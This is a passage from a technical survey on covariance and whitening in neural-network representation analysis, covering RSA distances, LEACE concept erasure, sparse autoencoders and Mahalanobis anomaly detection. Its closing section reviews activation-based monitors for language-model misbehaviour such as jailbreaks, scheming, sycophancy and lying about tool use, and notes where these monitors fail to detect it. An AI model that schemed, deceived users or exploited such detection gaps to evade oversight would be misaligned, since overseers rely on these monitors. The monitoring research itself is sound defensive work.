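Noise in the estimated mean response to each stimulus inflates these distances, as it does for class means estimated from small samples. With 100 whitened channels and ten responses per stimulus, this noise adds 20 to the expected squared distance between two stimuli, even if their true responses are identical.

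*Cross-validated distances* remove this bias. Researchers split the responses into independent sets 1 and 2, compute the difference δ between the two stimulus means in each set, and multiply the results:

d = δ₁ᵀΣ_noise⁻¹δ₂.

The noise in the two sets is independent, so it averages out of the product, and the expected value is the true squared distance. An estimate can be negative, which is necessary for estimates for identical stimuli to average zero. The correction to CKA works similarly, by leaving out products in which the same sample appears twice.

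Cross-validation makes the estimate less precise. For two identical stimuli in the example, the standard deviation is 2.8 for the ordinary squared distance and 4.0 for the cross-validated distance with a single split into halves. Averaging the product over all pairs of individual responses reduces the latter to 3.0.

### Whitening the errors instead of the activations

Errors in the estimated distances are correlated, because noise in the measured response to one stimulus changes all of that stimulus's distances to the others. An ordinary cosine between a brain's table of distances and a model's table treats these linked errors as independent.

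The *whitened unbiased cosine* compensates for this. Let d be the list of cross-validated distances, m the list that a model predicts, and V the covariance matrix of the errors in d. The measure is

dᵀV⁻¹m / (√(dᵀV⁻¹d) · √(mᵀV⁻¹m)).

It has the same form as the whitened cosine between activations, but V describes errors in distances and has one row per pair of stimuli. When noise dominates and is independent and equal across stimuli, the entries of V are, up to a constant, 4 on the diagonal, 1 for two pairs that share a stimulus and 0 for two pairs that do not. The errors of two distances that share a stimulus therefore have a correlation of 0.25.

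Together, these small correlations have a large effect. With 20 stimuli there are 190 distances. Errors that raise or lower all the distances together have a variance of 40 in these units, and errors that move one stimulus closer to or further from the rest have a variance of 20. Errors in the remaining 170 independent directions have a variance of only 2.

Whitening helps researchers choose between models. Suppose Δ lists the differences between two models' predicted distances, with half of its squared length in directions of variance 20 and half in directions of variance 2. Scoring the data with Δ gives a signal-to-noise ratio proportional to 1/√11, or 0.30. Scoring with V⁻¹Δ raises this by 74%, to √(0.5/20 + 0.5/2), or 0.52. V⁻¹Δ is the Fisher direction in the space of distances, so if V is correct, no linear score separates the two models better. Without whitening, researchers would need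 about 74% more responses per stimulus to get the same improvement.

With this V, the whitened cosine also turns out to be linear CKA. Let G be the centred table of dot products between stimuli. Each squared distance is a linear function of G, so we can write d = Ag, where g lists the independent components of G. For two pairs of stimuli, the entry of AAᵀ is 4, 1 or 0 by the same rule as before, so V = AAᵀ. If the model's table corresponds in the same way to h, then

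dᵀV⁻¹m = gᵀAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹Ah = gᵀh,

which is the numerator of CKA, and the same step gives the denominator. CKA on raw activations therefore whitens neither network but already accounts for the errors that distances share. Cross-validation adds a correction for noise bias, and using the noise covariance in the distances adds whitening of the activations. These are three separate choices, and a paper that says it used "whitened" RSA should say which it made.

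### What stands in for noise in a deterministic network

A language model given the same tokens twice computes the same activations, apart from rounding differences. So it has no noise covariance in the neuroscientist's sense, and a classifier could perfectly distinguish any two different activations. A researcher who wants to use these distances has to decide which variation to treat as noise.

Paraphrases are a natural substitute for repeats. The variation among ten wordings of each question can supply the covariance, and the distance then measures how well a probe could distinguish two questions despite differences in wording. This distance depends on which paraphrases are chosen. Including translations, for example, would make differences between languages count as noise. The sample can also be too small to estimate the covariance reliably. Two hundred questions with ten wordings each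 give 1,800 independent residuals, so the covariance estimate for a model with 4,096 coordinates would still need shrinkage.

Duong (2023), in *Neural network adaptive coding efficiency and stochastic representational geometry*, extends shape metrics to networks that are random by design. The extension uses ideas from optimal transport, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. The extended metrics compare the spread of responses to each input as well as their average. Duong applies them to variational autoencoders, which sample their internal representations at random, and to image classifiers trained with added noise. A researcher could apply them to an ordinary language model by adding noise to the input or to an earlier layer, but the result would then depend on the choice of noise.

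Retraining a network from several random starting weights also produces variation, which one can use to estimate which distances would recur in another training run. One must align the coordinates of the activations, for example by Procrustes, before averaging them across runs. Distances between inputs can be compared across runs without this alignment.

A last option is to replace Σ_noise⁻¹ with the Fisher information from the previous section, JᵀCov_p(γ)J, which gives little weight to directions that hardly affect the next-token probabilities. This needs no repeated measurements, but it makes the distances depend on the context.

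## Covariance in concept erasure, sparse autoencoders and anomaly detection

Methods that edit, decompose or monitor activations also use covariance matrices. In concept erasure, weighting by the covariance gives the smallest edit that erases the concept. In sparse autoencoders and anomaly detection, the benefit of using the covariance depends much more on the setting.

### Erasing a concept with the smallest edit

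Concept erasure changes activations so that classifiers can no longer detect a concept, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Researchers use it to reduce bias or to see how a model behaves without the concept. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) derive the smallest edit that prevents every linear classifier from detecting the concept.

Under a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess if and only if at least two classes have different mean activations. If the means are all equal, a classifier's average score is the same for every class, and replacing its varied scores with their average never increases the loss.

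For two classes whose means differ by δ, the edit must therefore remove δ. LEACE does this in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean μ and whiten with the total covariance Σ.
2. Project out the whitened δ. (With more classes, project out every direction that covaries with the labels.)
3. Undo the whitening and add back the mean.

For two classes, the result is

r(x) = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

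The factor δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is the score of x along the Fisher direction Σ⁻¹δ, the probe that mass-mean probing uses. LEACE therefore measures the concept with the filter Σ⁻¹δ and removes it along the corresponding pattern, δ. Using the within-class covariance instead would give the same edit, because this change only rescales the Fisher direction and the scale cancels.

This edit is the smallest because it changes each coordinate as little as possible. If the change to an activation is E(x − μ) for some matrix E, the change to coordinate i is the score of a probe, the i-th row of E. To equalize the class means, the average score must differ between the two classes by δᵢ. Of all probes with that difference, a multiple of the Fisher direction has the lowest variance, so it changes the coordinate least. Because this holds for each coordinate separately, weighting some coordinates more than others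 doesn't change the answer. The same argument works in coordinates along the axes of any matrix M that defines an inner product, so the edit minimizes the average squared change under every inner product, including those for Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with four equally common activations. The first coordinate is 1 or −1, independently of a label z that is also 1 or −1, and the second is the sum of the first and z. Here δ is (0, 2), and the best probe is (−1, 1), whose score is exactly z. The table adds a third method, which projects out the probe's weights:

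| Activation | z | Project out δ | Project out the probe | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

Projecting out δ removes too much because it deletes the whole second coordinate, including the part that came from the first. The average squared change is 2, compared with 1 for LEACE, which subtracts only z. Projecting out the probe removes too little, because the class means still differ and a new probe can rank the examples with an AUROC of 0.75. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) removes the remaining difference by training and projecting out one probe after another, much as Ying and colleagues did to separate truth directions. In this example, the second round would remove everything left in the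 representation.

LEACE needs the covariance only because it has to infer the label from the activation. Belrose and colleagues also derive a version for known labels, which shifts each class by the difference between its mean and the overall mean. With two equally large classes, the average squared change is ‖δ‖²/4, compared with ‖δ‖²(1/4 + 1/Δ²) for ordinary LEACE, where Δ is the Fisher distance. The extra change from not knowing the labels, ‖δ‖²/Δ², gets smaller as the concept becomes easier for a probe to detect.

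### How well erasure worked

Belrose and colleagues first removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. With a small edit, LEACE reduced linear gender classifiers to chance, about a hundred times faster than a competing method that needs gradient-based optimization. The accuracy of a classifier that predicts each person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often it recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited representations brought the gap back up to 0.158. The gap can return because LEACE equalizes the mean representations of men and women across all professions combined, so the means can still differ within a single profession, such as nursing.

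They then removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. For comparison, they used spectral attribute removal (SAL), which projects out the directions that covary with the labels but does not whiten. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last row is a baseline that predicts each token from its overall frequency.

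| Condition | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-30B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

SAL did more damage than LEACE in all seven models tested. Whitening may not explain the whole gap, because SAL also lacks the term that preserves the mean activation. LEACE still left Pythia-12B worse than the frequency baseline, so even the smallest possible edit can be very destructive when applied at every layer.

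Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on part of speech, partly because removing equally many random directions did almost no harm. That control is weak because random directions may account for much less variance than the directions that covary with part of speech. Seventeen random directions out of 4,096, for example, account for only 0.4% of the variance on average. A better control would remove unrelated directions with the same total variance as those removed to erase part of speech.

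LEACE can also lengthen activations. In the example it moves (1, 0) to (1, 1), whereas an orthogonal projection never lengthens a centred vector. In early experiments, activations at some layers grew until the model failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing LEACE with the orthogonal projection. The mixture still equalizes the means because both methods remove δ. When the data has exactly the covariance used for fitting, LEACE cannot increase the total variance, because the part it removes is uncorrelated with the part it keeps. So the growth probably came from numerical errors or from activations unlike the fitting data.

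### Training sparse autoencoders on whitened activations

As explained earlier, a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary. If x̂ is the reconstruction and f lists how active each feature is, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + β · (f₁ + f₂ + …),

where β sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. This version is called a ReLU autoencoder. A *Top-K* autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active features for each input.

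Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained both kinds of sparse autoencoder with and without PCA whitening, on one middle layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They estimated the total covariance from 20,480 activations for Pythia and 32,768 for Gemma, or 27 and 14 per dimension. They applied the sparsity penalty in the whitened space but undid the whitening before measuring reconstruction error.

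The table gives averages over models and settings. The first two rows measure reconstruction by the share of variance explained and by how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. Sparse probing measures how well single features classify inputs. The last two rows measure disentanglement by deleting 20 features. One tests whether the deletion removes a misleading correlation, and the other tests whether it affects only the intended class.

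| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Text prediction | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a misleading correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Affecting only one class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved sparse probing for both kinds of autoencoder and made reconstruction slightly worse. It improved disentanglement for ReLU autoencoders, but the differences for Top-K autoencoders were not significant. The largest relative gain, 372%, started from a score of 0.021. Even with whitening, ReLU autoencoders scored lower on both disentanglement tests than Top-K autoencoders without whitening.

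Part of the ReLU gain may come from a change in sparsity. Sarawatula and Klindt matched runs by β, but whitening changes the scale of the activations, so the same β can produce a different number of active features. Top-K autoencoders fix that number, so their results are a cleaner test of the effect of whitening.

Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening worsens reconstruction by making the autoencoder use capacity on noisy directions, but the loss does little to encourage this. Suppose that dictionary vectors have length 1 in the whitened space, and that two features each contribute one standard deviation, along axes with standard deviations 10 and 1. Reconstructing them reduces the squared error by 100 and 1, respectively. Their penalties are 10β and β without whitening, but both are β with it, so whitening further favours the feature on the axis with the larger standard deviation.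 If the autoencoder does learn noisy features, the more likely cause is its random initial weights, which don't distinguish between whitened directions.

A two-dimensional simulation by Sarawatula and Klindt supports the theoretical case for whitening. They mixed two sparse sources and searched over all pairs of dictionary directions. The sparsest solution was not the true dictionary before whitening, but it matched the true dictionary well afterward. This fits a known property of uncorrelated sources. If a matrix A mixes such sources and each has unit variance, the data have covariance AAᵀ. Any whitening matrix W then makes WA a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so the true directions become perpendicular. But the language-model autoencoders had at least 16,384 features in at most 2,304 dimensions, too many for all their directions to be perpendicular.

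### Where to compare whitened features

Whitening also affects how one should compare the learned features. The ordinary cosine between decoder vectors in the whitened space equals their whitened cosine in the original space, while for encoder vectors it equals the MCS.

Undoing the whitening can greatly change the cosine between two vectors. In the earlier example with Σ = diag(100, 1), two vectors that were perpendicular after whitening had a cosine of 0.98 in the original space, so someone searching for duplicate features in that space would wrongly merge them. Steering, however, requires the original-space vector, because that is the vector added to the activation.

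To compare features from a whitened and an ordinary autoencoder, one should convert both sets to the same space and use the same covariance. Correlating the features' activations on the same inputs avoids having to choose a space or covariance.

### Measuring whether concepts add up

If an image model represents each concept separately, the embedding of a red square should be the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square". In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that, under their assumptions, a model needs this structure to recognize unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts. To test for it, they estimate each concept value's vector by averaging the centred embeddings of all images with that value. They compute R², the share of the embeddings' variance that the sums of these vectors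 explain.

A dominant direction can inflate R². Let λᵢ be the variance along axis i of the cloud and rᵢ the share of it that the sums explain. Then

R² = (λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

Whitening makes all the variances equal, so the whitened R² is the plain average of the rᵢ. Uselis and colleagues illustrate the difference with three hypothetical two-dimensional cases:

| Embedding | R² | Whitened R² |
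|---|---|---|
| Exact sum of two concept vectors | 1 | 1 |
| First concept strong, considerable noise | 0.813 | 0.509 |
| No information about the second concept | 0.991 | 0.564 |

The third case shows the problem best because the ordinary R² almost ignores the short axis. If the sums fit the long axis perfectly, the formulas imply that the short axis holds about 1% of the variance and that the sums explain 13% of that 1%, an amount that averaging can pick up from noise.

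Uselis and colleagues then measured the whitened R² of image models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on three datasets. They first projected the embeddings onto the directions that concept probes use, which keeps whitening from amplifying noise in other directions. The scores were between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Models with higher scores also classified unseen combinations more accurately.

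A whitened R² of 0.5 is hard to interpret on its own, since the hypothetical embedding that lacked a whole concept scored 0.564. It could mean that every axis is half linear, or that half the axes are linear and the others are noise. Listing the rᵢ alongside the variances would distinguish these cases. The argument for whitening relies on the constructed examples, and would be stronger if whitened R² predicted accuracy on unseen combinations better than ordinary R² does.

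### Distance from a distribution as an anomaly score

Anomaly detection compares one activation with a distribution, whereas the measures in earlier sections compare two vectors or two networks. Researchers fit a mean and a covariance matrix to activations from ordinary inputs, then flag any input whose activation has a large Mahalanobis distance from the mean. If the activations are Gaussian, the flagged inputs are those whose activations have the lowest probability density.

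Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the standard version for classifiers in 2018. It gives each class its own mean but uses a shared within-class covariance, as Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. An input's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.

This works well for inputs very unlike the training data, but often fails for similar ones, such as photographs of classes the network has not seen. The squared distance sums contributions from every axis, and most of them may be irrelevant. For Gaussian activations with 768 coordinates, the squared distance of an ordinary input has a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of 39. Shifting inputs by three standard deviations along one axis raises the mean by only 9, which gives an AUROC of 0.56. A probe along that axis would reach 0.98, but nobody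 knows in advance which axis to use.

Ren and colleagues found this pattern in a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and tested on CIFAR-10, which has other classes. The unfamiliar images stood out along the 120 longest axes but not along the rest. Their *relative Mahalanobis distance* subtracts a background term:

relative distance to class k = (z − μ_k)ᵀΣ_w⁻¹(z − μ_k) − (z − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(z − μ₀),

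where z is the activation, μ_k is the class mean, Σ_w is the within-class covariance, and μ₀ and Σ₀ are the mean and total covariance of all the training data. The score is again the smallest value over the classes.

The subtraction removes every direction that does not help separate the classes. After whitening with Σ_w, the total covariance is the identity plus the spread of the class means. In directions perpendicular to that spread, the class means coincide and the within-class and total covariances are both the identity, so the two terms cancel exactly. With K classes, at most K − 1 dimensions remain.

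The table gives AUROCs for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs. CLINC contains requests to a digital assistant, including some that the assistant doesn't support.

| Model and data | Ordinary distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier trained from scratch, CIFAR-100 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Genomics classifier trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100, before fine-tuning | 0.672 | 0.799 |
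| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100, after fine-tuning | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| BERT, CLINC, before fine-tuning | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| BERT, CLINC, after fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.976 |

The relative distance gave no improvement on CIFAR-100 and CLINC once the models were fine-tuned on the familiar classes. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed the irrelevant variation. On genomics data, the relative distance still raised a fine-tuned BERT's AUROC from 0.559 to 0.720.

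Because of this cancellation, the relative distance also cannot detect an anomaly that lies entirely outside the K − 1 dimensions. With only one class, the distance is always zero. With two classes, such as safe and unsafe, it depends only on the score along the Fisher direction, so it adds no information beyond an ordinary probe.

Ordinary Mahalanobis distance also performs unevenly across models. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) links this to large differences in activation length, which violate the Gaussian assumption. Scaling each activation to length 1 before fitting consistently improved detection in tests on 44 image models.

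### Monitoring language models

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether anomaly scores can catch kinds of misbehaviour that a safety classifier was not trained on. They trained a classifier, based on Gemma 2 9B, with safe and unsafe conversations, leaving out seven kinds of failure. They then fitted a Gaussian to its final-layer activations on safe conversations and added a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance to the classifier's score. The table gives the percentage of bad conversations caught when the threshold flags 1% of familiar safe ones.

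| Kind of failure | Classifier | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 53.8 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Feng and colleagues report an average increase from 38.8% to 44.8%, but these averages include unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 38.1%. Adding the distance improved detection of every kind, although three remained almost undetectable. A score based on perplexity gave a similar but slightly smaller average gain.

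The distance also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the classifier alone flagged none. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the fitting data reduced this to 7.6%, without lowering the average detection rate. The extra examples increase the estimated variance in the directions that distinguish Swahili, so Σ⁻¹ gives those directions less weight. But the harmful test conversations were not translated into Swahili, so the result doesn't show whether the adjusted detector would catch misbehaviour in that language.

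*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that unusual wording can matter more than harmful content. Its Mahalanobis score flagged 84.5% of attacks that used GCG, an automatic method for constructing adversarial prompts, in Qwen2.5-7B and 99% in the 14-billion-parameter version. For harmful requests without a jailbreak, the rate ranged from 27% in Llama-3 to 92% in the larger Qwen model.

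The reference data determine what counts as unusual. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) follows the 2018 method with safe and unsafe prompts as the two classes, so a prompt counts as unusual only if it is unlike both, and a familiar unsafe prompt counts as normal. One baseline in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) estimates its mean from safe examples but its covariance from the whole training pool. If half of that pool is unsafe, the squared distance between the safe and unsafe means is below 4, as shown in the section on estimating the covariance. That difference would be too small to detect in 4,096 dimensions, where ordinary squared distances vary by about 90. Estimating the covariance from safe examples alone would avoid this problem.

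The same baseline sets its scale from its training examples' distances, which is risky when data are scarce. With 8,000 Gaussian examples in 4,000 dimensions and no regularization, the average squared distance is about 4,000 for the examples used to fit the covariance but about 8,000 for new ones from the same distribution. A threshold based on the first group would flag nearly every new input, so researchers should set it on separate safe examples, as Feng and colleagues did.
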